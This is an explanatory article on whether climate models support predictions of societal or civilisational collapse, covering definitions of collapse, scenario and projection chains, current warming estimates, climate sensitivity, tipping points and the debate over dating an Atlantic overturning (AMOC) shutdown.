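# Do climate models support predictions of ecological and civilisational collapse?

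## What does climate-driven collapse mean, and how would a model show it?

Climate-driven collapse is the hypothetical breakdown of human societies, or of the living systems that support them, caused by global warming. In popular debate, predictions of collapse usually include a number. Some people name a date for the end of civilisation, such as 2050, while others expect warming to kill billions of people or drive a billion from their homes.

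Climate models alone cannot settle any of these claims. They calculate temperature, rainfall, ice, winds and ocean currents, but none of them simulates governments or grain markets. A claim about civilisation also depends on further models, or on someone's judgement about what people will do in a hotter world, and on some idea of what counts as collapse.

### Definitions and degrees

Researchers have not agreed on a definition of climate-driven collapse. A common starting point is the table of terms in *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022), an article that called for more research on the worst outcomes of warming. The head counts below are based on a world population of about 8.3 billion.

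| Term | Meaning | People lost |
|---|---|---|
| Societal collapse | A state fails or a political order breaks apart, with a fairly rapid, lasting and large loss of capital and of the system's identity; deaths and illness may rise steeply | No fixed number |
| Global decimation | The world loses 10% or more of its population, and critical systems such as food suffer severe disruption | About 830 million |
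| Global catastrophe | The same, with a loss of 25% | About 2.1 billion |
| Extinction | No humans remain | Everyone |

Strictly speaking, the last three terms refer to the probability of such a loss within a stated period, so a claim about global catastrophe is incomplete without a period. Kemp and colleagues concede that the cut-offs are partly arbitrary. They chose 10% for a loss with historical precedents and 25% for one without. Anyone who predicts more than two billion deaths is therefore predicting something close to a global catastrophe in this sense.

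Three philosophers, Steel, DesRoches and Mintz-Woo (2022), in *Climate change and the threat to civilization*, start from what societies do instead of from how many people die. For them a civilisation has collapsed when it can no longer keep up the essential functions of government, above all security, the rule of law and the supply of food and water. They describe three degrees of severity:

- **Local collapse:** vulnerable places break down while the rest of the world largely adapts.
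- **Broken world:** collapse is widespread among cities and sometimes takes whole countries. Some large cities and national governments survive, with persistent shortages of food and water.
- **Global collapse:** people have all but abandoned every large city, no working nation state is left, and world population has fallen significantly.

They say plainly that these are not predictions. They describe global collapse as an extension of the broken world, in which further climate impacts cause the weakened survivors to collapse too. The process might take a century or more, which is hard to reconcile with a single date for the end of civilisation.

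An event can count as collapse under one scheme but not the other. A government can fail while nearly all its citizens survive, and a country could in principle lose a tenth of its people and keep its courts open. Evidence for one kind of collapse is therefore not necessarily evidence for the other, and a model needs to include a different quantity to show each.

Some existing definitions would classify a successful switch to renewable energy as a collapse, as Steel, Belotti and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Dynamic Collapse Concept for Climate Change*. Graeme Cumming and Garry Peterson, for example, define collapse as a lasting loss of a system's identity and capital within roughly 25 years. If the world gave up oil by 2050, the oil companies, pipelines and tanker fleets would disappear along with their value, quickly and more or less permanently. By that definition, the energy system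 would have collapsed even though people still had electricity. Steel and his colleagues raise a similar objection to Kemp's definition, which relies on political fragmentation, because breaking up an over-centralised system can leave people better off. They propose that a society collapses when its collective capacity falls so far that it loses its basic functions throughout, in a way that is hard to reverse. This definition treats the central government as one system among several, so a state can fail without its society collapsing.

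This dispute matters mostly for less severe cases. Two billion deaths are clearly different from an energy transition, but whether a country in civil war has "collapsed" depends on the definition. Florian Jehn, who writes the literature review Existential Crunch, observed in 2023 that phrases such as "drastic decrease" have no agreed measure, and that readers need to know which definition an author is using before they draw conclusions.

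### One state and the whole world

In their 2022 article, Steel and colleagues discuss Syria as their example of local collapse. They cite model simulations in which human-caused warming made the kind of drought implicated in the civil war more than twice as likely, but they acknowledge that political conflict and incompetent government may have been crucial.

Even if climate change helped Syrian society to collapse, that gives little support to the claim that climate change is bringing down civilisation until someone shows how a breakdown in one country spreads to others. Syria had a little over 20 million inhabitants when the war began, about 0.3% of humanity. The arrival of Syrian refugees fed right-wing populism in Europe, but European states went on functioning.

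Kemp and his co-authors also expect failure to begin in particular regions and then spread to larger scales. But historians and archaeologists have only had local collapses to study. Steel, DesRoches and Mintz-Woo admit that accounts of how several of these might grow into a broken world are somewhat speculative.

It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and treat a reassuring global figure as evidence that every country is safe. The Maldives might regard the risk of collapse at 1.5°C of warming as intolerable when Canada would not. Steel, Phillips and colleagues (2024) argue in *A forward-looking approach to climate change and the risk of societal collapse* that localised risks are already apparent, and they use the island state of Tuvalu as a case study. The Maldives and Tuvalu together hold fewer than one in ten thousand of the world's people, so a model that reports only world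 totals would barely register the loss of both.

### The chain of models

Researchers estimate how emissions could lead to any of these outcomes by feeding the results of one model into the next, and each model adds its own uncertainty.

The chain begins with an emissions scenario, an assumed path of future greenhouse gas emissions and land use. Researchers develop these scenarios with integrated assessment models that link the economy and the energy system to emissions, starting from assumptions about population, technology and policy. *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) sets out the newest set of seven scenarios. CMIP7 is the seventh phase of an international programme in which climate modelling centres run the same experiments and compare results. The scenarios range from the highest, in which governments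 roll back their climate policies, to the lowest, in which the world stays as close to 1.5°C as the designers think plausible.

Climate models then turn emissions into a changed climate. They differ in how much carbon dioxide stays in the air and in how strongly temperature responds to it. *Scenario set-up and the new CMIP6-based climate-related forcings* (Frieler, Lange and colleagues, 2026) shows the second difference in five climate models, whose output a project called ISIMIP prepares for researchers who study impacts. Given the same emissions, the gap between the hottest and coolest of the five at the end of the century is about 3°C if emissions are very high and about 1.5°C if they are low.

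A scenario's label is therefore a poor guide to how hot the world gets. *Scenarios for CMIP7*, an explainer from the consortium of integrated assessment modellers (IAMC), gives expected warming in 2100 of between about 1.5°C and almost 3.5°C across the new set of scenarios. Because of uncertainties in the climate system, however, the explainer also gives a possibility of warming above 4°C.

ISIMIP then prepares the climate output for impact models by correcting it against observations and refining it to daily values on a half-degree grid, about 55 kilometres at the equator. Separate teams feed the same data into models of crops, rivers, fisheries, fires, permafrost and other systems. These models also involve choices, such as how to treat carbon dioxide. Extra carbon dioxide can help plants grow and use water more efficiently, which offsets some of the damage from heat. To isolate that effect,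 the project includes runs that hold carbon dioxide at its 2015 level.

In the last link, a failed harvest or a flooded coast leads to lost income, deaths, migration or conflict. Physics helps least here because modellers have to estimate, often from past behaviour, whether people will adapt, trade, move, ban exports or fight.

Because the uncertainty builds up along the way, researchers often report impacts per degree of warming and leave out the year. Frieler and colleagues recommend this in many applications because it makes results from hotter and cooler climate models easier to compare. Anyone who converts "at 3°C" into "by 2060" is assuming an emissions path and a climate sensitivity (the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide), and should state both.

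### Scenario, projection and forecast

A scenario describes one way the future might go. Van Vuuren and colleagues require only that each of their scenarios be plausible, meaning that its likelihood is not negligible. They give no probabilities because, they say, the available methods need subjective judgements that researchers do not widely share. They do expect the scenarios at the two extremes to be less likely than those in the middle, because they designed the extremes to push the limits of plausibility.

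A projection is what a model calculates for a given scenario, such as how temperature would change if emissions followed a certain path. A forecast, or prediction, concerns what will actually happen. The World Bank makes the same distinction in its climate glossary, where projections depend on assumptions "that may or may not be realized". The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, defines a climate prediction as an estimate of the climate's actual evolution, usually in terms of probability. The California Public Utilities Commission reprints that definition next to the one for projections in its *reference sheet of climate adaptation terms*.

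A little notation shows how much a forecast of collapse would need. Let S stand for an emissions scenario, T for a level of warming, I for a set of impacts and C for collapse within a stated period. If each link in the chain depends only on the one before it, then

P(C) = Σ P(S) × P(T | S) × P(I | T) × P(C | I)

where the upright bar means "given" and the sum runs over every combination of scenario, warming and impacts. Climate projections help to fill in the second term. The scenario designers deliberately leave the first one open. The last term, the chance that given impacts bring a society down, is the one with the least research behind it.

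Suppose, using invented numbers, that a very high emissions path has a 10% chance of occurring and would bring a 50% chance of 4°C of warming. Suppose also that 4°C would bring a 20% chance of a severe world food crisis, and that such a crisis would bring a 10% chance of global collapse. The probability of collapse by this route is then 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. A writer who reports only the final step, as "a one in ten chance of collapse", overstates that probability a hundredfold. Other routes would add to the total probability of collapse.

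The formula is also too simple because it leaves out the feedback from collapse. A collapsing world would burn less fuel and be less able to protect itself against the next drought.

### Exposure and harm

Many of the most alarming figures in the literature are counts of exposure, meaning the number of people who would live in hazardous conditions. Kemp and his co-authors, for example, overlaid maps of projected temperatures for around 2070 and projected population, and counted about 2 billion people in places with an average annual temperature above 29°C. About 30 million people live in such heat now, mostly in the Sahara and on the Gulf coast.

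This calculation shows where heat and people would coincide under one high emissions scenario and one assumption about population growth, so the count rises with the number of births as well as with the temperature. It does not estimate deaths or migration. To estimate deaths, a researcher would need to know how many of the 2 billion could afford cooling, how many work outdoors, and how mortality responds to heat of that kind. To estimate migration, they would need to know who wants to leave and who can. Kemp and colleagues treat risk as the product of the hazard, exposure to it, vulnerability, and the response.

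Cascading impacts occur when an extreme event sets off a series of further disruptions. The IPCC's *Annex I Glossary* associates them more with how vulnerable people and systems are than with the size of the original event. A flood that is a costly nuisance in one country can be a disaster in a more vulnerable one.

The people who produce exposure figures are often more careful than those who repeat them. Readers tend to add the word "collapse" themselves. Steel and colleagues reviewed the literature on planetary boundaries and on the range of climates in which humans have mostly lived, and found that researchers almost never apply the word to human societies.

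### Produced, assumed or left out

A model may produce a claimed collapse, assume it, or be unable to represent it.

A model produces collapse when its equations lead to collapse without anyone having written it in. This can happen in HANDY (Human and Nature Dynamics), in which population, wealth and natural resources affect one another and, for some settings, population grows too large and then crashes. *The HANDY model with non-renewable resources and societal effects* (2026) is a recent addition to this small family of models. Such a result is evidence about the world only to the extent that the equations resemble the world, and evidence about climate change only if they include warming among the causes.

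When a researcher assumes a collapse, or part of one, the result depends on that assumption. Kemp and his co-authors also laid their heat map over a 2021 index of fragile states, and warned of a possible belt of instability if political fragility does not improve significantly in the coming decades. They state that condition openly and call the index a rough proxy. The map cannot show whether heat will make a state fragile, because fragility was an input.

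The remaining case, where a model cannot represent collapse, is the easiest to overlook and probably the most common. Van Vuuren and his co-authors asked the teams behind the new emissions scenarios to leave out all effects of climate change on society and ecosystems, including effects on farming and economic growth. They did so because impact researchers will use the scenarios to calculate those effects, and would count them twice if the scenarios already contained them, and because the integrated assessment models cover only some of the possible damage. They add that the omission matters most for the high-warming scenarios, where the damage would be greatest. So a scenario in which population and income hold up at 3°C of warming is not evidence that they would do so in reality.

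The ISIMIP runs that Frieler et al. describe have a similar limit. They hold population, land use and farm management at 2015 levels until 2100 to isolate the effect of the climate. World population in those runs therefore stays the same even if the crop models show harvests failing on every continent.

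## How much warming is now expected, and how much cannot be ruled out?

If governments keep their current climate policies, the world will probably be 2.5 to 3°C warmer in 2100 than in the late nineteenth century. Warming had reached about 1.3°C by 2024. Two organisations publish well-known annual estimates of warming by 2100 under current policies, and their latest figures differ by only 0.1°C. This agreement is partly coincidental, because the organisations attach different probabilities to their headline figures.

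### The latest estimates

The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) projects 2.8°C of warming by 2100 under current policies, and 2.6°C if countries deliver their latest pledges in full. These figures come from the October 2026 edition of its annual Emissions Gap Report, which compares countries' climate promises with the goals of the Paris Agreement, and are reported in Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026). A month later, Climate Action Tracker, a research project that rates governments' climate policies, projected 2.7°C under current policies in its *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026). Its estimate falls to 2.6°C if governments meet their 2030 and 2035 targets, and to 1.9°C if they also keep every long-term promise they have announced.

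UNEP's 2.8°C is the level the world has a 66% chance of staying below, according to Jendrischik (2026) in *Emissions Gap Report 2026*, an article for a German clean-energy site. There is a 10% chance of more than 3.4°C. A bell curve fitted to those two points has its middle at about 2.5°C. Climate Action Tracker's 2.7°C is a median, with half the possible outcomes above it, so its central estimate is roughly 0.2°C higher than UNEP's, although its headline number is lower. Climate Action Tracker notes that UNEP used the tracker's data from 2025, so the two estimates are not independent.

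Small year-to-year changes in these figures mean little. *World goes over climate cliff* (Beament, 2026) reports that the tracker's figure for current policies was 2.7°C from 2021 to 2024, fell to 2.6°C in 2025 and has now returned to 2.7°C. According to the NewClimate Institute, one of the tracker's partner organisations, the 2025 drop came largely from a new way of extending China's emissions to 2100. The tracker attributes this year's rise mostly to updated historical data and refined projections. IIASA's *New climate pledges only slightly lower dangerous global warming projections* records a larger change in UNEP's figure, from 3.1°C in the 2024 edition to 2.8°C in 2025. UNEP's figure has since stayed at 2.8°C.

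Warming can no longer be kept below 1.5°C. On the lowest path remaining, warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C and has about an even chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100, according to UNEP's summary, reposted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). That path would require governments to cut emissions by 45% between 2025 and 2035, but their new pledges would cut them by 11 to 15%.

### RCP8.5 and "business as usual"

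Many studies of climate damage describe a much hotter world than this because they used a scenario called RCP8.5. RCP stands for "representative concentration pathway", and 8.5 is the extra energy, in watts per square metre, that greenhouse gases and other human influences would add to the climate in 2100. The scenario's designers assumed in 2011 that population would grow to about 12 billion, technology would improve slowly, governments would adopt no climate policies, and the world would burn far more coal. Its successor, SSP5-8.5, combines rapid economic growth with heavy use of fossil fuels, and carbon dioxide emissions reach about 126 billion tonnes a year by 2100, roughly three times as much as now.

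RCP8.5 was the only one of four pathways whose designers assumed no effort to limit emissions. Its emissions were near the top of the range of published scenarios without climate policy, but many readers took it for what would happen if governments did nothing, and called it "business as usual". Researchers found it convenient because strong warming stands out from the natural variation in the weather. Many climate modelling centres ran it, so impact researchers had a great deal of data for it.

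In their 2026 design for the new scenarios, Van Vuuren and colleagues write that emissions as high as those in SSP5-8.5 "have become implausible", citing the falling cost of renewable energy, the emergence of climate policy, and recent trends in emissions. Global emissions grew by 1.7% a year on average between 1990 and 2015 but have grown by 0.8% a year since 2016, according to UNEP data reported in Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). Van Vuuren and colleagues accept that the future may still fall outside the range of their scenarios.

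The emissions data for the final scenarios came out on 1 September 2026. In *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, Hausfather (2026) calculated the warming under each one and, for comparison, under the older scenarios. The table shows four of the seven new scenarios alongside SSP5-8.5.

| Scenario | What happens to policy | CO₂ in 2100 (billion tonnes a year) | Warming in 2100: median (5–95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
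| SSP5-8.5 (old) | No climate policy, fossil-fuelled growth | 126 | 4.6°C (3.5–6.2) |
| High | Governments roll back current policies | 55 | 3.3°C (2.6–4.4) |
| Medium | Policies stay as they were in 2025 | 34 | 2.9°C (2.2–3.9) |
| Low | Governments rapidly strengthen policy | −9 | 1.8°C (1.3–2.7) |
| Very low | Governments keep the overshoot of 1.5°C as small as is plausible | −6 | 1.6°C (1.1–2.5) |

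A negative number means that people remove more carbon dioxide from the air than they emit.

The highest scenarios in the three previous generations all led to between 4.6 and 4.9°C in 2100, so this is the first large fall at the top of the range. People disagree about what it means. Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist, has argued for years, often with the energy researcher Justin Ritchie, that RCP8.5 was implausible from the start. He says its coal use did not fit any realistic account of energy markets, and that climate researchers left the mistake uncorrected long after the evidence was available. If he is right, the top of the range fell mostly because an error was removed, and climate policy deserves little credit.

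Hausfather accepts much of this. SSP5-8.5 leads to about 1.7°C more warming than current policies. Hausfather attributes only about 0.7°C of that difference to real progress in cutting emissions, and the rest to the scenario never having been very likely. But Hausfather also defends the scenario as an estimate of the worst case at the time, which people later presented as the expected outcome. Hausfather and the climate researcher Glen Peters had already objected to calling it "business as usual" in *Nature* in 2020.

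The disagreement is over whether RCP8.5 was a reasonable worst case in 2011, when coal use had been growing fast for a decade. The answer matters for the reputation of climate science, but much less for claims of collapse. Either way, a prediction for 2100 based on RCP8.5 or SSP5-8.5 describes a world well over 1°C hotter than the central estimate for the highest new scenario.

The older impact studies can still be useful. If one of them found that a certain crop fails at 3°C, the finding may still hold, but it would apply at a later date. The world passes 3°C in roughly the 2060s under SSP5-8.5, in the 2080s under the new high scenario and around 2110 under the medium one. The population and wealth of the people affected will also have changed by then. Findings that appear only at 4 or 5°C are less applicable, since none of the new scenarios has a median that high in 2100. Like RCP8.5, SSP3-7.0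 is above the new range. Kemp and colleagues used it for their count of 2 billion people in extreme heat, and its median warming of 3.7°C in 2100 exceeds that of the new high scenario.

Warming reaches 2°C around 2050 in the medium scenario and in the 2040s in the high scenario. Anyone who predicts that civilisation will collapse by 2050 therefore has to explain how about 2°C of warming would cause it, rather than point to damage at 4°C.

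The new high scenario has lower emissions than the old one, SSP5-8.5, but it assumes a world less able to adapt. SSP5-8.5 describes a rich world with plenty of money for sea walls and air conditioning. The modelling teams found that a world of regional rivalry, in which countries struggle to adapt, could also produce emissions as high as the new scenario's, and they chose that world because it seemed more relevant to high-end risks. The medium scenario's economic assumptions are also less favourable than before. Its world population peaks at 10.1 billion around 2080 and is about a billion higher in 2100 than in the earlier version.

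### The spread within one scenario

Hausfather used FaIR, a simple climate model that calculates global temperature from emissions much faster than a full climate model, so it can be run many times with different assumptions about how the climate responds. He used 841 versions, all consistent with observed warming and ocean heating. The 5 to 95% range leaves out the coolest 5% and the hottest 5% of the results.

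In the medium scenario this range runs from 2.2 to 3.9°C, and about 25 of the 841 versions (about 3%) reach 4°C by 2100. A bell curve through the two points from UNEP's estimate gives a similar chance of reaching 4°C, about 2%.

The range for the medium scenario is 1.7°C wide, while its median is only 0.4°C below that of the high scenario. So uncertainty about the climate matters more to the temperature in 2100 than the choice between freezing current policies (medium) and rolling them back (high). The medium scenario with a sensitive climate could easily lead to more warming than the high scenario with a less sensitive one.

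For the same reason, retiring SSP5-8.5 does not rule out the temperatures that people associate with it. The high scenario reaches 4.4°C at the top of its range, close to the median for SSP5-8.5, with about half the carbon dioxide. Interpolating within that range gives the high scenario perhaps a one-in-eight chance of reaching 4°C or more by 2100.

An overall probability of reaching 4°C by 2100 would also require a probability for each scenario, which the designers don't assign. If, for illustration, the high scenario has a one in five chance and the medium scenario accounts for the rest, the chance of 4°C by 2100 is about 5%. Including scenarios in which governments strengthen their policies would probably lower that figure, while including futures with higher emissions than the high scenario would raise it.

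These ranges all depend on a simple climate model, FaIR. For the hottest of the old scenarios, Hausfather's version of FaIR gives 0.1 to 0.3°C less warming late in the century than the IPCC's assessment. Modelling centres began running the new scenarios on full climate models only in 2026, and their results may shift the ranges.

### Climate sensitivity and carbon feedbacks

Most of the spread comes from climate sensitivity. To a good approximation, each doubling of carbon dioxide eventually adds the same amount of warming, so

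ΔT = S × log₂(C / C₀)

where S is the sensitivity, C₀ is the concentration before industrialisation (about 280 parts per million) and C is the new concentration. At 560 parts per million the logarithm equals 1 and the eventual warming is simply S. In the versions of FaIR that Hausfather used, the median for S is 3°C and the 5 to 95% range is 2.0 to 5.1°C. The same air could thus bring eventual warming of 2°C or of 5°C.

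That range extends further above the median than below it, and feedbacks are a large part of the reason. If nothing but temperature changed, a doubling of carbon dioxide would warm the planet by about 1.2°C. But warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, and shrinking ice and changing clouds alter how much sunlight the Earth reflects. If f is the share of the final warming that these feedbacks supply, then

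S = 1.2 / (1 − f)

If f is 0.6, S is 3°C. Reducing f to 0.5 lowers S by 0.6°C, to 2.4°C, while increasing it to 0.7 raises S by 1°C, to 4°C. Underestimating f therefore produces a larger error in S than overestimating it by the same amount. Even if scientists' uncertainty about f followed a bell curve, their uncertainty about S would have a fat tail, with very high values much more likely than a bell curve would suggest.

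The upper tail is thinner for warming by a particular date than for climate sensitivity. In the FaIR versions, the 95th percentile for sensitivity is 1.7 times the median, but for warming in 2100 under the medium scenario it is about 1.3 times the median. The oceans take centuries to warm through, and the delay is longer if sensitivity is high. Some of the difference between a sensitive climate and an insensitive one would therefore appear only after 2100.

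The carbon cycle adds uncertainty. Plants, soils and oceans now absorb roughly half of the carbon dioxide that people emit. Warming tends to weaken that uptake, and thawing permafrost releases more carbon, but researchers don't know how strong these effects will be. In earlier rounds, the modelling centres gave every climate model the same concentrations of carbon dioxide. Van Vuuren and colleagues now ask the centres to start from emissions wherever possible and have each model calculate how much carbon stays in the air. They expect this to widen the range of concentrations. So if the next full models disagree more than the last ones did, some of the extra disagreement will come from uncertainty that earlier rounds left out. FaIR already makes this calculation, but it treats the feedbacks as fairly smooth and largely leaves out abrupt changes in the climate system.

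### Why warming continues after 2100

Warming could continue after 2100, which is only a conventional end date for projections. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for so long that temperature depends mainly on total emissions to date, so warming continues until net emissions fall to about zero. In the medium scenario, the world is still emitting 34 billion tonnes a year in 2100. UNEP's rule of thumb, in the summary that Desdemona Despair reposted, is that every 200 billion tonnes adds about 0.1°C. If emissions stayed at that level, they would add about another 0.8°C by 2150.

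The risk of extreme warming therefore grows after 2100. In Hausfather's runs of the medium scenario, the chance of passing 4°C rises from about 3% in 2100 to about 25% in 2150, and eventually to around half if emissions continue. In the high scenario, the chance of passing 4°C is about 60% by 2150 and 95% by 2300, and roughly a fifth of the runs pass 5°C by 2150. The figures for after 2100 are much less reliable as forecasts, because the scenario designers extend each emissions path past that date by rule, without modelling the economy or the energy system that would produce it.

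## Could climate tipping points cause sudden or runaway change?

Tipping points could cause sudden change in some regions within decades, and a few may already have started ice loss that will continue for thousands of years. The evidence for runaway warming, in which the planet heats by several more degrees whatever people do, is much weaker.

The warming estimates for 2100 largely leave out abrupt change, so they may not capture tipping points that could lead to collapse.

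### How a system tips

A tipping point is a threshold beyond which part of the climate moves to a different state. *Limited impact of Greenland meltwater on abruptness and reversibility* (Mehling, Bellomo and colleagues, 2026) quotes the IPCC's definition, which says the change often happens "abruptly and/or irreversibly". The change can also be slow, as when an ice sheet takes thousands of years to melt after passing its threshold.

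Tipping needs a feedback that reinforces the original change. The top of the Greenland ice sheet, for example, is cold partly because it is high. As the ice melts, its surface sinks into warmer air and melts faster. Snowfall can make up the loss for a while, but not above a certain temperature.

A short equation reproduces this behaviour:

dx/dt = x − x³ + p

Here x is the state of the system, with −1 for "ice intact" and +1 for "ice gone", and p is the push from outside, such as warming. The term x is the reinforcing feedback, and −x³ stops it from growing without limit. With no push, the system can rest at either −1 or +1. Suppose it starts at −1 and p rises slowly. At first x creeps upwards, reaching about −0.58 when p is 0.385. Just beyond that point the intact state no longer exists, and x climbs to about 1.15. If p then returns to zero, x settles at +1 instead of returning to −1, an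 effect called hysteresis. The ice returns only if p falls below −0.385.

*Predicting tipping points* (2026) describes two other ways a system can tip. Random variation, such as a run of freak winters, can knock a system out of its old state before the push reaches the threshold. A push that grows too quickly can tip a system that would not have tipped if the same push had been applied slowly. This is called rate-induced tipping, and it has become important in the debate about the Atlantic.

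### Near thresholds and slow consequences

The most widely used thresholds come from a 2022 review of 16 parts of the climate system, based on hundreds of studies. Its lead author, Armstrong McKay (2022), explains the review in *Exceeding 1.5°C global warming could trigger multiple climate tipping points*. The table shows seven of the 16, with the coral threshold updated from the University of Exeter's *Global Tipping Points Report 2025*. Ranges are in brackets.

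| Element | Threshold (°C of warming) | Time the change takes (years) | Effect on global temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-water coral reefs | 1.2 (1.5 in the 2022 review) | About 10 | Negligible |
| Greenland ice sheet | 1.5 (0.8–3.0) | 10,000 (1,000–15,000) | +0.13°C |
| West Antarctic ice sheet | 1.5 (1.0–3.0) | 2,000 (500–13,000) | +0.05°C |
| Permafrost, abrupt local thaw | 1.5 (1.0–2.3) | 200 (100–300) | +0.04°C by 2100 and +0.11°C by 2300, for each degree of warming |
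| East Antarctic basins below sea level | 3.0 (2.0–6.0) | 2,000 (500–10,000) | +0.05°C |
| Permafrost, large-scale collapse | 4.0 (3.0–6.0) | 50 (10–300) | +0.2 to 0.4°C |
| AMOC | 4.0 (1.4–8.0) | 50 (15–300) | −0.5°C |

Four of the seven thresholds have central estimates at or below 1.5°C, a level the world can no longer avoid passing. But the ranges are so wide that nobody can say exactly which thresholds we have crossed. According to the key messages on the Global Tipping Points website, parts of the polar ice sheets may already be past theirs.

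Coral reefs are the clearest case of a threshold the world has passed. Warming has reached about 1.4°C, and bleaching hit more than 80% of the world's reefs between 2023 and 2025, according to the Planetary Security Initiative's *Report by the University of Exeter, Global Tipping Points October 2025* (2025). The loss is fast, and serious for people who depend on reefs for their living, but it has almost no effect on global temperature.

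The ice sheets are near a threshold but respond very slowly. In *Reversible Atlantic overturning despite continued Greenland ice sheet melt*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) warmed a climate model by 0.2°C per decade and let its Greenland ice sheet respond. When warming reached 6°C, after about three centuries, Greenland had lost a little over 20% of its ice, enough to raise the sea by about 1.5 metres. The ice sheet kept shrinking after temperatures levelled off, and cooling the planet only slowed the loss. A coastal city could therefore become impossible to defend because of warming that happened centuries earlier. This is a grave prospect, but ice loss this slow would not end civilisation by 2050.

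A better candidate for sudden change is the ocean south of Greenland, where cold surface water sinks in winter. If the sinking stops, it could cause sharp regional cooling within about a decade, even if the wider Atlantic circulation survives. *Key drivers of large scale changes in North Atlantic atmospheric and oceanic circulations* puts the likelihood of such an event at about 36% based on the latest full generation of climate models, and about 45% based on the previous one.

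### Why the AMOC might shut down

The AMOC carries warm, salty water north near the surface of the Atlantic. In the far north the water cools, becomes dense enough to sink, and flows back south at depth. The flow is about 17 million cubic metres of water per second (17 sverdrups).

The Atlantic overturning circulation carries salty water north. Salt makes the water denser, which helps it sink, and the sinking keeps the circulation going. If warming or meltwater makes the northern surface water lighter, less of it sinks, so the current slows and brings less salt, which slows it further. The oceanographer Henry Stommel showed in 1961 that such a circulation could have an "on" and an "off" state. Whether the real ocean can switch between them is unclear, as the review *Atlantic overturning* acknowledges.

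An AMOC shutdown would cool the North Atlantic and shift tropical rain belts, affecting the monsoons of Africa and India. In *Substantial Risk of 21st Century AMOC Tipping even under Moderate Climate Change*, van Westen, Vanderborght and colleagues (2024) write that global warming would offset the cooling over north-western Europe during this century, but they still expect severe effects on society. Estimates of when the AMOC might shut down therefore do not predict when civilisation would end.

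### How sea-surface temperatures produced a date

The best-known predicted date for a collapse comes from Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023), in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*. They looked for statistical signs that the circulation was losing stability and extended the trend, rather than simulating the ocean.

Nobody measured the AMOC continuously before 2004, so the study used monthly sea-surface temperatures in the subpolar North Atlantic from 1870 to 2020 as a proxy. It removed the seasonal cycle, then subtracted twice the global average temperature change to remove the effect of global warming. The remaining temperature signal should fall when the AMOC carries less heat north.

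They then assumed that the proxy follows an equation much like the one above, with random noise added:

dX = −[A(X − m)² + λ] dt + σ dB

X is the proxy, A and m are constants, σ is the strength of the noise dB, and λ is the push. λ starts below zero, and when it reaches zero, the stable state vanishes and the AMOC tips.

As λ approaches zero, the pull back towards the resting state weakens. The system recovers more slowly from each disturbance, so each month's value resembles the previous month's more closely, and the swings get larger. These are the early-warning signals. If v is the variance of the proxy, a measure of the size of its swings, then

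A|λ| = (σ² / 4v)²

so if the variance doubles while the noise stays the same, the system has covered three quarters of the distance to the threshold.

Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen found that both signals had been above their normal range since about 1970. They assumed that λ had moved towards zero in a straight line since 1924, the starting year that fitted best, and extended the line. One method gives a tipping year of 2057. Their preferred method, which fits the equation directly, gives 2065, with a 95% confidence interval of 2037 to 2109.

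In 2023 Scimex told journalists in *The Atlantic Ocean current could collapse by 2050* that the AMOC might shut down as early as 2025 "and no later than 2095". Those dates became famous, but they are the ends of a 95% interval, which does not set a latest date. In August 2025 Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen published an *Author Correction* for a coding error that had shifted the estimate by eight years. Claims based on this work that the AMOC could collapse "from 2025" therefore rely on the uncorrected version.

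### What critics say about the date

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty that remains if the equation, the proxy and the straight line are all correct. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen acknowledge that the true uncertainty is larger.

Their estimate depends heavily on how they correct the proxy for global warming. In their own checks, subtracting the global average change once instead of twice moves the estimated tipping year from 2065 to 2123, with an interval of 2075 to 2288. They prefer subtracting it twice because that gives the best match to independent estimates of the AMOC between 1957 and 2004.

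Ben-Yami, Boers and colleagues (2024) tested the approach more widely and concluded that the uncertainties are too large to predict a tipping time. Even when they accepted the assumed mechanism, they obtained tipping dates from 2050 to 8065 using different proxies and data sets, according to TerraDaily. Morr, Ben-Yami and colleagues (2026) reached the same conclusion in *Extrapolation from historical data cannot reliably predict the time of a potential AMOC collapse*.

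The temperature proxy may also respond differently to the AMOC depending on how strong the AMOC is. *Regime shifts of AMOC-sea surface temperature relationship* (Fan, Chan and colleagues, 2026) examined simulations covering a wide range of climates. For each sverdrup of change in the AMOC, subpolar temperature (relative to the global average) changes by 0.09°C when the AMOC is strong, 0.31°C at intermediate strength and 0.12°C when it is weak. Clouds and other atmospheric effects cause most of the difference. Larger temperature swings could therefore reflect a change in this relationship rather than a less stable AMOC. In the paper's main model, the AMOC passes through these three regimes between about 1985 and 2100, so the problem probably affects only the end of the 1870–2020 record. It will be more serious for future monitoring with the same proxy.

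*Probability Estimates of a 21st Century AMOC Collapse* (2024) used a different data set, a reconstruction of conditions at the southern edge of the Atlantic, and obtained an average tipping year of 2050. This agrees with the earlier mid-century estimate, but the paper says the agreement may be a coincidence, and its method also has the weakness of extrapolating from a short record.

Direct measurements cannot yet show reliably whether the Atlantic overturning circulation is declining. The array of instruments across the Atlantic at 26°N has operated since 2004, and *Key drivers* cites an estimate that it needs 29 to 67 years of data to do so.

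None of this shows that the AMOC is safe. If the method cannot establish when the AMOC will tip, it cannot show that tipping will come later than about 2065.

### What climate models find

Climate models consistently project that the AMOC will weaken. The projected loss by 2100 is about 5 sverdrups with low emissions and 8 with high emissions, according to *Low variability of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation throughout the Holocene*. In its last assessment, the IPCC noted that none of the latest models showed an abrupt collapse this century. But Mehling and colleagues point out that the IPCC lowered its confidence that no such collapse will happen from high to medium, partly because the models left out meltwater from Greenland.

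Mehling and colleagues ran the climate model EC-Earth3 under SSP5-8.5, with and without a high but physically plausible flow of meltwater from Greenland. With the meltwater, the AMOC weakened only about 10% more by 2100. By the end of the 23rd century, it had fallen to about 3.5 sverdrups, compared with 7.5 without the meltwater. The decline was never abrupt, and the circulation recovered when the researchers brought carbon dioxide back down.

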